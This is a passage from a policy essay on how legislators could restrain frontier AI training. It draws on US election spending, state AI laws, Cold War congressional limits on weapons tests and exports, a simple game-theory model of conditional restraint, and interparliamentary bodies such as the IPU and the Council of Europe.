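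These measures would slow Chinese developers without limiting American ones. They could also make a later agreement harder. Under a permanent ban, an American negotiator would need a new act of Congress before offering chips to China in return for limits on training. Legislators who want both export controls and a treaty could let the president ease the ban if China accepted matching limits and inspectors confirmed that it was complying.

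### Election money

Two funding networks spent heavily on who would vote on these bills. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, has Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its donors. Public First wants stricter oversight and gets much of its money from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending and results soon after the vote:

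| Network | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

The win rates, 85 and 59 percent, are a poor measure of which network used its money better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. Candidates backed by the industry's side also lost. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, was defeated in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, even though two committees spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing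 Graham, who lost*.

The networks did most of their spending before the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. November's results are therefore a poor test of what either side's spending achieved.

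AI's effect on those results is also uncertain. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But people may say this when a pollster raises the subject, and HR NEWS cites polls in which voters did not rank AI among their main concerns.

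Donations do not guarantee votes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. But the industry's side needs fewer votes than its opponents do, since 41 senators can stop a bill. Public First's most lasting gain may be the election to the House of Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who bring experience from writing major AI laws in Colorado and California.

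### State laws as a substitute

States legislate on AI much faster than Congress. They enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of those laws cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes, but California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. Several leading laboratories have their headquarters in California, so one state can bind much of the industry.

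Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argues that states can test different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He objects to any multi-year freeze on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). National politicians have been reluctant to block state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

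The industry objects that 50 sets of rules would be expensive and sometimes contradictory. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, cites laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He says the burden falls hardest on small firms. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but this rests on its own assumptions. The small-firm argument is weaker for frontier laws, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts nearly every small company.

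State laws are also vulnerable to pressure from Washington. Fiefia's own bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to a state Senate leader calling it "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, before any court had ruled. A December 2025 presidential order also threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states that pass "onerous" AI laws.

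The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California could not agree with China on matching limits on training. A state ban on large training runs might also move them to another state. Even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. State legislators can do more by setting requirements for any developer selling in the state, such as reporting incidents and publishing safety plans. Once companies already meet those requirements in California and New York, Congress can impose the same ones nationally at little extra cost to them. A president who wanted an agreement abroad could then promise measures that American companies had already shown they could carry out.

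## Laws and resolutions that limited a technology before a treaty did

Congress has several times acted to limit a weapon while the president opposed an agreement or was in no hurry to negotiate one. In 1973, the Senate passed a non-binding resolution containing a draft treaty. In three later cases, Congress cut off money for tests or stopped exports. Treaties followed in three of these four cases, but the United States joined only one of those treaties. The cases are well known because they had results, so they are a poor guide to how often such efforts succeed.

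### A draft treaty against weather warfare

Between 1966 and 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia in the hope that heavier rain would soften North Vietnamese supply roads, set off landslides and wash out river crossings. Senator Claiborne Pell, a Democrat from Rhode Island, wanted a treaty to outlaw this kind of warfare before anyone learned to steer hurricanes or trigger earthquakes. He introduced a resolution in 1972, and a revised one in February 1973 with 18 co-sponsors, two of them Republicans.

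Senator Pell drafted the treaty himself, although such resolutions usually ask the government to seek an agreement and leave the terms to diplomats. The full text appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Weather Modification* (1974). The treaty would have banned any use of weather, climate, earthquake or ocean modification as a weapon, along with research directed at such weapons. The parties would have reviewed the definitions after five years, and any of them could have left on three months' notice. The Senate adopted the resolution on 11 July 1973 by 82 votes to 10. A treaty needs at most 67 votes, so the administration knew early that an agreement of this kind could win Senate approval.

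For six months the administration did nothing visible. Its public position was that the technology was too uncertain, and violations too hard to detect, for anyone to judge a treaty. Privately, the State Department no longer believed this. In the autumn of 1973, Herman Pollack wrote to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Action Memorandum From the Director* that he doubted whether the position, which he had presented to the Senate a year earlier, was "any longer credible". He conceded that it did not answer Pell's argument for acting before the techniques existed, and that his own department thought physical constraints severely limited their military value. Most of the agencies that had studied the question would have supported early consideration of a ban unless someone showed that weather weapons were essential. The Defense Department disagreed. Pell could not see this debate, but he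 had allies in the executive branch who could use his resolution to argue their case.

At his confirmation hearing in September 1973, Kissinger admitted that he did not know the resolution but promised to take it "extremely seriously", because the Senate and an assembly of NATO legislators had both supported the idea. Pell kept pressing him in public, in private and by telephone, and in January 1974 held a hearing to ask why nothing had happened. Pollack announced that the president had ordered a Defense Department study. When Pell questioned him, Pollack agreed that the order was only a week or so old, and he said that Pell's interest had had a constructive effect on the decision. The Defense Department, which had refused to discuss the rainmaking programme even in closed session, now offered a secret briefing. It took place in March, and the committee published the transcript in May.

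President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at their Moscow summit in July 1974 to discuss limits on environmental warfare. The Soviet Union then proposed a broader ban at the United Nations. At a meeting in August, the deputy defence secretary complained that he did not understand the Soviet motive. Kissinger suggested that Soviet leaders had probably wanted something to sign at the summit, or feared that American technology was ahead of theirs, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*.

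American officials disagreed mainly about how much to ban. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban every hostile use. Civilian Pentagon officials favoured a narrower ban that covered only long-term, widespread or especially severe effects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits but could accept the narrower ban. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* includes the objection that this ban would rule out "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". President Ford chose the narrower ban anyway, as Kissinger recorded in *National Security Decision Memorandum 277*.

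The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1975, and 34 countries, including the United States, signed the convention in May 1977. The US Senate approved it 98 to 0 in November 1979. The convention forbids hostile environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another party. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. The ban might not cover a few days of cloud seeding over one supply road, and it does not cover any of the research that Pell wanted to stop.

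Pell's resolution probably did more to put the subject on the agenda than to change what either government wanted. The president ordered the study in response to it, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, and the study led to the talks. But the weapons had little military value, and Moscow wanted an agreement too. When the armed forces have this little to lose from a restriction, a persistent senator with 82 votes may be enough. Congress has needed stronger tools when they had more to lose.

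### The ban on anti-satellite tests

In August 1983, Pell led eight senators to Moscow, where they met Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov. Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other countries also held back. The Soviet Union had last tested one in June 1982. The United States was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at satellites, but had not yet tested it against an object in space.

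George Brown, a California Democrat in the House, wanted to stop the United States from testing an anti-satellite missile against a target in space. The House supported him in 1984, the Senate did not, and the two chambers compromised. The compromise barred such tests until March 1985 and then allowed up to three, if the president first certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on these weapons. President Reagan sent the certificate in August 1985. The law made him wait another 15 days, and the Pentagon briefly postponed the test when its lawyers found that the period had not ended, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). On 13 September the missile destroyed an ageing research satellite. Congress had delayed the test but could not prevent it, because the law let the president certify his own good faith.

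The Senate debate that year was about bargaining power. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a moratorium as "a signal of our good faith". John Warner, a Virginia Republican, called it "a unilateral concession" that would weaken American negotiators in Geneva, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon*. Kerry got only 35 votes, but Brown's amendment passed the House 229 to 193. It partly avoided Warner's objection because the ban would end if the president certified that the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

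Brown's side won in December 1985, when Congress put a ban on tests against objects in space into a catch-all spending bill. The Pentagon looked for a way around it. Peace Magazine, which supported the ban, described a plan to aim the weapon at the heat of a star, which the law did not protect. Congress renewed the ban despite a May 1987 White House paper, *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program*, that defended the missile as a deterrent. By 1988 the administration had stopped asking for money to test it. The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* reported that the House then rejected a permanent ban, 205 to 197, but that there was no longer a test programme for it to stop.

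Opponents had a serious argument that the freeze favored the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* pointed out that the Soviets already had a working interceptor, which they had tested at least 18 times, and concluded that Andropov's offer was an attempt to stop the United States from catching up. Brown's supporters answered that the Soviet system was crude and largely ineffective. Both sides could have been right, since a halt preserves any existing lead, but whether that matters depends on how useful the lead is.

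The Soviet Union did not resume its tests, even after the American one in September 1985. But the two governments never made their parallel restraint into a treaty, and their restraint had no effect on other countries. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, the United States shot down a failing one in 2008, and India and Russia later held their own tests. In April 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth at satellites, and invited other countries to do the same. In *The U.S. ASAT Test Ban*, Lambakis (2022) criticised this pledge as one-sided, much as Warner had criticised Kerry's.

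### When does restraint pay?

Brown's condition made restraint less risky, and some simple algebra shows by how much. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain a technology. Our country's payoff is:

- R if both restrain
- T if only the other country does
- P if neither does
- S if only we do

Let p be the chance that the other country restrains. If we restrain, we can expect pR + (1 − p)S on average. If we don't, we can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Suppose R exceeds T, so that we would rather match the other side's restraint than exploit it, and P exceeds S, so that we would rather race than be the only one holding back. Restraint then pays if

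p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The numerator, P − S, is what a government loses by restraining itself alone. R − T is what it gains by matching a partner who restrains. With R = 8, T = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 2), or 50 percent, so a government that put the other side's chance of restraint at 40 percent would refuse to restrain itself.

Now suppose a clause ends our restraint if the other side does not match it. If the restraint would otherwise last four years and we discover after one year that we are alone, we get 0 for that year and 2 for each of the other three, an average of 1.5. With S at 1.5, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20 percent. The same government would now agree, even though it trusts the other side no more than before, because it loses less if that trust is misplaced.

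The benefit depends on how quickly we find out:

| Time until we discover that we are alone | S | Chance of restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 20% |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 33% |
| 3 years | 0.5 | 43% |
| Never | 0 | 50% |

Anti-satellite tests were close to the top row of the table or better. Governments track objects in orbit, so a successful attack on a satellite is hard to hide, and the Air Force could have resumed testing its missile once the ban ended.

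The argument fails if T, the payoff for racing while the other side shows restraint, exceeds R, the payoff when both sides show restraint. Suppose T is 9 because a country that races alone gains a decisive advantage. We would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better for us whether or not the other side shows restraint, so no level of trust would be enough to justify restraint.

The other side's restraint can still help if it is conditional on ours. Suppose the other country will also stop restraining after a year if we race. Racing would then give us 9 for one year and 2 for the next three, an average of 3.75, far below the 8 that each country gets from lasting restraint. With S at 1.5, restraint would be the better choice for us if there were only an 11 percent chance that the other country's restraint was conditional on ours. Andropov's moratorium was such an offer. It gave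 Congress reason to expect that the Soviet Union would not hold back while the United States tested freely, although the Soviet reaction to the September 1985 test suggests that the threat was partly a bluff.

These payoffs are invented, and real governments disagree about them. Much of Kerry and Warner's disagreement was about the size of S. But the formula helps identify what would have to change to win over a particular opponent. A colleague who thinks the other side will cheat may accept a good exit clause, but one who thinks winning the race is worth more than mutual restraint will not.

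### Nuclear tests and the vote of 1999

By the early 1990s, the United States had agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water, and to keep its underground tests below 150 kilotons. Congress moved to limit the remaining tests after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to Soviet testing in October 1991. In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year moratorium that would end if any former Soviet republic tested.

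The first Bush administration resisted a halt to nuclear testing. It carried out an underground test within days of signing an arms reduction agreement with Russia, and President Boris Yeltsin reportedly told congressional leaders that he was disappointed by its refusal to stop. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Defence Secretary Dick Cheney disputed the argument that a halt would discourage countries such as Iraq and North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons.

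Three senators, the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell, wrote an amendment to limit nuclear testing in stages. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record for 3 August 1992, was attached to an energy and water spending bill and allowed the government to spend money only on tests that met its conditions. Testing would stop for nine months. The government could then conduct up to 15 tests over the next three and a quarter years, and none after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Colleagues who worried about the safety of existing warheads could vote for this version because it left time for safety tests. President Bush opposed the limits but signed the bill, which also funded a giant particle accelerator he wanted in Texas.

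His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the halt in 1993 and conducted none of the 15 tests the law allowed. The law also stopped British testing, because Britain used the American site in Nevada. France and China continued longer, but both had stopped by the summer of 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the deadline in the American law, and Clinton was the first to sign.

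Congress helped produce this treaty, but the Senate later rejected it. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, after Republicans had won control of the chamber. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it in committee for two years. Democrats demanded hearings and a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 the majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them a vote within two weeks. They accepted before they had enough votes to win. When the treaty's supporters saw that they would lose, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a delay needed unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused.

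On 13 October the Senate voted 48 to 51, with one senator answering "present". Only four Republicans voted for the treaty. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. Even if the vote had not been rushed, supporters would have needed 19 more votes to reach 67.

The 1992 amendment needed only a simple majority and a president unwilling to veto a spending bill. Its 52 Senate co-sponsors were enough to stop American tests but far short of the two-thirds majority needed to approve a treaty. Pell had counted his votes before negotiations began, while the test ban's supporters didn't learn how many they had until the final week. A legislator who wins a domestic limit by a narrow margin should therefore start looking for the remaining votes well before a treaty reaches the Senate.

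The exit clause was also weak because it allowed American tests to resume if any foreign state tested. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. On a literal reading, their tests lifted the legal ban less than two years after it took full effect, although neither country was the rival whose restraint had made the law possible. Since then, restraint has depended mostly on the policy of presidents, who have chosen not to resume explosive tests partly because the weapons laboratories learned to check warheads with simulations and other experiments. The treaty has never come into force, because it requires ratification by a list of countries that includes the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

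### Landmine exports and the Ottawa treaty

Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator from Vermont who had been on Pell's trip to Moscow, began with exports, the part of the landmine problem that was easiest to limit. His one-year moratorium on selling or transferring anti-personnel mines abroad became law on 23 October 1992 as part of a defence bill. According to his office's *Landmines & Cluster Munitions*, it was the first law by any government to prohibit these exports. The moratorium did not depend on what other countries did. It hardly needed to, because American companies exported few mines by then and the United States lost little by acting alone. In the formula, P and S were almost equal, so the threshold was close to zero.

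The European Parliament soon followed with a call for a five-year moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines, according to the findings in a 1993 bill before Congress. Congress extended the American moratorium, and in September 1994 President Clinton told the UN that the United States wanted to eliminate the mines eventually. By 1995 some European countries had gone further. Belgium had outlawed producing, using and exporting the mines, France had announced an end to production, and Austria's armed forces had renounced their use.

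As other countries restricted antipersonnel landmines, Senator Patrick Leahy cited their actions to argue for limits at home. In the summer of 1995, the Senate voted 67 to 27 for his one-year moratorium on American use of the mines. That September, he told colleagues that France and Austria had just gone further, according to the Congressional Record. The moratorium became law but was not due to begin until 1999. The Pentagon objected strongly, and before the moratorium took effect, Congress gave the president power to waive it.

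In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The Clinton administration wanted to keep mines in Korea and preferred to negotiate in the UN-linked Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China would take part but any member could block a decision. A majority of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the administration's refusal to sign the Ottawa text, according to the committee's report to Congress. Leahy and Chuck Hagel, co-author of the Kyoto resolution, tried and failed to use the budget to stop new American deployments from 2000. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States, and by 2021 it had 164 parties, according to FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group that favours joining.

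Leahy helped start a process that led to a treaty the United States would not join. American policy on mines then changed with the president. George W. Bush decided in 2004 to end the use of mines that stay active indefinitely, Barack Obama restricted the others outside Korea, Donald Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored most of them in 2022. The Heritage Foundation (2022) responded with a budget condition that opposed restraint, urging Congress to ban spending on destroying American mines so that a later president could use them.

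The treaty is now under strain. Russia, which never joined, has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty.

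These withdrawals partly support the Clinton administration's argument that a ban needs the major military powers. Finland had promised never to use these mines, whatever Russia did. When Russia began to look like a direct threat, giving up the mines while Russia kept them seemed riskier. The treaty did not let Finland suspend its promise towards Russia alone, so it had to either keep the whole promise or leave. But the treaty worked for more than 25 years without Russia, China or the United States, and its members destroyed over 50 million stored mines. A ban that allowed such suspensions might have kept Finland in, but members might also have kept many of those mines, because almost every country could have named a neighbour that had not joined.

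### Where AI differs

In the anti-satellite and nuclear cases, Congress limited what the government itself did with public money, so it could stop a test by refusing to pay for it. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training runs, so Congress would need to regulate the companies directly to stop the training. That would require penalties and officials to enforce the law, and companies with a great deal to lose would challenge the law in court. Leahy's export ban is a closer precedent because it restricted private sales, though the companies it affected had little business to defend.

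Private development also makes it harder for another government to rely on a president's promise. When Congress cut off money for anti-satellite tests, Soviet leaders could see that the Air Force had no authority to continue them. A president who promises to limit AI training is promising on behalf of several companies, any of which might challenge the limit in court or move work abroad. Other governments would have reason to ask for a statute before they relied on the promise, so legislators would have a larger role in a conditional AI commitment than they had in the weapons cases.

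AI is also changing much faster than these weapons did. Nearly four years passed between Pell's resolution and the signing of the convention, and about as long between the Hatfield amendment and the test-ban treaty. Four years before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. A treaty that takes four years to negotiate could end up regulating systems that nobody builds any more.

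Speed also weakens exit clauses. The worked example assumed that after a year of restraining alone, we could return to the race and do as well as if we had never stopped. Suppose instead that the other side's lead compounds, so that each of the remaining three years is worth 1 to us rather than 2. S would then be 0.75, and we would need a 38 percent chance that the other side restrained to justify restraint ourselves, up from 20 percent. If AI that improves itself could produce a lead that nobody can close, a year might be far too long. An AI clause would therefore need short review periods, perhaps a few months, or a limit mild enough that a country could catch up after finding that it had restrained alone.

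AI training is also harder to observe than a nuclear explosion, which seismometers in other countries can detect. A large training run uses the same buildings, chips and electricity as ordinary commercial computing, and a company can improve a model without any visible event. Weather modification posed a similar problem. Pollack warned Pell in 1974 that a small plane seeding clouds would be difficult to detect, and that officials would struggle to tell military research from civilian work on clearing fog at airports. The negotiators therefore left research and most small-scale uses out of the convention. An AI agreement with the same exclusions would omit much of what worries supporters of restraint. One that covered those activities would depend far more on inspections or technical monitoring to detect breaches sooner.

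Drafters would still have to decide whose conduct could lift the limit and who would judge that conduct. If any foreign developer could lift it, as any foreign state could under the nuclear law, one laboratory in a third country might end an agreement that the United States and China were both keeping. Naming the countries whose restraint matters and letting Congress add others would be safer. The president will have the best intelligence about a breach, but a president who disliked the limit could certify one on weak evidence. Reagan's certificate of good faith in 1985 suggests that requiring a signature alone would do little to prevent this. Congress could require the evidence to go to the intelligence committees of both chambers, and let the limit lapse for only a few months unless both chambers voted to end it permanently.

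## Working with legislators in other countries

A conditional limit is easier to defend at home when legislators in another country are trying to pass a matching one. Legislators can coordinate through an interparliamentary body, an organisation whose members are parliaments or legislators from several countries. Such a body already has staff, regular meetings and access to the United Nations, but its texts have to suit a wide membership. Legislators who already agree can instead form an alliance for one purpose, which can act within weeks but represents only the people who chose to join.

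Large bodies tend to adopt mild texts, partly because unanimity becomes much less likely as membership grows. If each delegation independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a clause, the chance that all of them accept it is 63 percent with nine delegations and about one in 1,000 with 135. For 135 delegations to have about an even chance of unanimity, each would need a 99.5 percent chance of accepting the clause. Real delegations influence one another and often tolerate a clause they dislike, so the true odds are better. But drafters who want unanimity still have to remove almost anything that a few members would refuse.

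### The Inter-Parliamentary Union

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) had 183 national parliaments as members in late 2025, according to its *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025). Its resolutions are not binding. Delegates began debating AI at an assembly in Angola in October 2023, according to an IPU memorandum. Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania then led work on a resolution, and 26 delegations proposed amendments, including those of China, Russia, Iran and France. On 17 October 2024 the assembly unanimously adopted the resolution, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024). More than 650 legislators from 135 parliaments attended, according to the Canadian Group's *The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union’s resolution* (2024).

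The members asked for rules that balance innovation with safeguards, and for parliamentary oversight and international cooperation, according to a later concept note from the IPU (2025). Almost any legislator could vote for that, but the resolution is still useful in one respect, because Chinese and Russian delegates helped amend it and did not block it. Officials in those countries would therefore find it awkward to dismiss it as a Western project.

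The IPU can also act without unanimity. Christophe Lacroix, a Belgian legislator preparing a resolution on autonomous weapons, told the IPU (2023), "We don't need unanimity and we will not get it". He thought support from most members would still send the UN a strong signal. The assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in March 2024. But even in this text about weapons, members called a ban on research "unrealistic", partly because civilians do so much of it, according to the IPU's *Outcomes of the 148th Assembly in Geneva*. The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on a research ban, so its supporters should expect little help from the IPU on that point.

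A conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 went further than the 2024 resolution. More than 200 legislators and parliamentary staff from 65 countries adopted the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), in which they asked governments and companies to agree quickly on safety measures and to set red lines for AI. They did not name any red lines, and none of their 13 recommendations to parliaments repeated the request. Many of the recommendations concern training, sources of expertise and the use of AI inside parliaments. Two would help a legislator who wants restraint. One is that parliaments should create or strengthen bodies that scrutinise AI development, and the other is that they should look for new ways to talk to other countries about AI, including through parliamentary diplomacy.

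The next text adopted by formal vote left out the request for red lines. In Istanbul on 18 April 2026, the IPU's committee on democracy and human rights adopted *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), which asked parliaments to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, choose people to take part in exchanges, join international talks on AI and improve their own expertise. The committee counted more than 60 parliaments that had taken "significant action" on AI, but its examples of such action included taking part in public consultations. At an IPU session in Istanbul that day, Rempel Garner complained that industry leaders still dominated the debate about regulation (Aydın, 2026, *PAB 152. Genel Kurulu'nda "Yapay Zeka Konusunda Parlamenter Yetkinin Uygulanması" oturumu yapıldı*).

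The IPU's staff have been bolder than its voting members. The IPU's AI page lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks. Its issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, offers legislators practical steps on extreme risks, meant to strengthen democratic accountability and international cooperation and to support public safety.

The staff then organised a webinar on how parliaments could set limits. The announcement, the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, lists four dangers:

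- cyberattacks that use AI, including threats to nuclear command and control
- AI that helps non-experts develop biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

The speakers on the programme included Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act; Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament; Greg McLean, a Canadian MP; and Andrei Baciu, a member of Romania's Chamber of Deputies. They can introduce bills and amendments at home, but speaking at a webinar doesn't commit them to do so, and a staff paper lacks the authority of an assembly vote. Supporters could ask the assembly to vote on one narrow red line, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, and accept that some members would oppose it.

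Trahan could speak at an Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) event, but the US Congress left the IPU in 1998, according to PassBlue's *Tough times for legislators as more women and youth still fall short* (2018). An IPU paper published more than 20 years later still listed Congress as a non-member. Bromund pointed out in *Why the United States Should Not Join the Inter-Parliamentary Union* (2009) that the IPU began as a way to connect legislators from established democracies. It now also admits parliaments that cannot seriously oppose their governments, including China's National People's Congress, so it is a rare place for legislators to meet Chinese counterparts. But those counterparts can't deliver a vote that their leaders oppose, and the US Congress would not consider itself bound by a resolution its members had no part in adopting.

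These texts can't have much effect until legislators take them up in their own parliaments. Kenya's delegation to Kuala Lumpur did this in the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference*, which it addressed to the Speaker and ended with its own recommendations. Baciu has proposed an AI committee for Romania's parliament, which fits the declaration, but he described the idea in DCNews' *AI influențează deja cum gândim și votăm* after a meeting with a UN official, so the IPU deserves at most some of the credit. Many parliaments also lack the technical advice to go further, a problem legislators raised repeatedly at a week of AI meetings in Geneva in July, according to the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026).

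Some standing bodies wait for governments to act first. When the assembly of South-East Asian parliaments met in November 2026, Ferdinand Hernandez, a senior member of the Philippine House, called AI "a growing threat" and asked for cooperation. He also said the assembly's resolutions would be "patterned on what transpires in ASEAN", the regional organisation of governments, according to the Daily Tribune's *Hernandez* (2026). Such a body can help carry out an agreement, but legislators who want their governments to go further will need another forum.

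### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has a parliamentary assembly whose members come from the national parliaments of its 46 member states. The assembly can recommend a treaty to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, but cannot negotiate one. In October 2020 the assembly recommended a legally binding instrument on AI, possibly a convention, based on a report by the Italian legislator Deborah Bergamini.

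In September 2019 the ministers had already set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The assembly may have helped put the subject on the agenda by asking for guidelines on AI and human rights in 2017, but by 2020 it was adding support to a project under way. That support still had some value because governments had not yet settled whether the result would be binding.

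Negotiators finished the text in 2024, with the United States, Canada and Japan taking part. It opened for signature on 5 September that year, as Parliamentarians for Global Action (2024), an international network of legislators, reported. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The duties vary with who is using AI and for what purpose:

| Activity | What the convention requires |
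|---|---|
| Use of AI by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | States must apply the convention's rules |
| Other use by private companies | States must address the risks, but may choose other measures |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Activities to protect national security | States may exempt them, but must respect international law |
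| National defence | Nothing |

The exemptions cover much of what worries supporters of restraint. A laboratory could train a far more powerful model in private without breaching the convention. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a test, so it might fall within the exception for harmful testing, but only if someone showed that it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The rules for companies are weaker partly in order to include the United States, whose negotiators reportedly wanted the convention to focus on public bodies. The assembly criticised this difference in treatment before the ministers adopted the text.

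Legislators can still make some use of the convention. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In a country that has ratified the convention, a member of parliament could ask to see that assessment, and a committee could take evidence on it. The duty covers uses of AI, so it would support a red line on mass manipulation better than a cap on training.

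The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it in May 2026 but is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. A European legislator could therefore help by pressing their own country to ratify.

### The Grand Committee and Mark Zuckerberg

The International Grand Committee on Disinformation began because Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not appear before a British committee. In the autumn of 2018 its chair, the Conservative MP Damian Collins, and his Canadian counterpart, Bob Zimmer, wrote to Zuckerberg together and invited committees elsewhere to join them. Legislators from nine countries, 24 in all, met in London on 27 November. Zuckerberg declined again, and the members left an empty seat for him. Richard Allan, a Facebook policy executive,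 took their questions.

The legislators signed a short set of principles, agreeing that technology companies should answer fully to national legislatures and that social media companies should be liable if they disobey a legal order to remove harmful content. They had organised in a few weeks what would have taken the IPU months. The principles did not oblige any of the nine parliaments to pass a law.

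The committee met again in Ottawa in May 2019, with legislators from about ten countries. This time the Canadian hosts formally summoned Zuckerberg and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. Facebook sent two less senior employees. The Canadians then voted for a standing summons that would apply if either executive entered Canada. The foreign members could add publicity, but they could not give the Canadian committee legal power over people in California. Zuckerberg had already appeared before the US Congress and leaders of the European Parliament in the spring of 2018, probably because those institutions could do Facebook more harm.

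At a third meeting, in Dublin in November 2019, the members called for a moratorium on political ads that targeted narrow groups of voters with false or misleading information. Facebook continued to exempt politicians' ads from fact-checking. Twitter had announced a ban on most political ads eight days before the meeting, and Google restricted the targeting of political ads less than two weeks after it. Both decisions followed months of criticism from many directions, so the timing is weak evidence that the committee caused either.

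Canada's Elections Modernization Act had a clearer effect, leading two companies to change their products because of a law in a single medium-sized market. The Act, passed in December 2018, required large online platforms to keep a public register of political advertisements. Facebook built one, while Google stopped accepting such advertisements in Canada for the 2019 election.

The Grand Committee may have had more influence on legislation in Britain. Collins's own committee called for an independent regulator in February 2019, and the government proposed one two months later. Collins then chaired the joint committee that examined the draft bill and served briefly as the minister in charge, and the plan became the Online Safety Act in 2023. But Britain would probably have passed a law of this kind without the foreign legislators, because of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that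 had exploited Facebook users' data, and a long campaign about children's safety.

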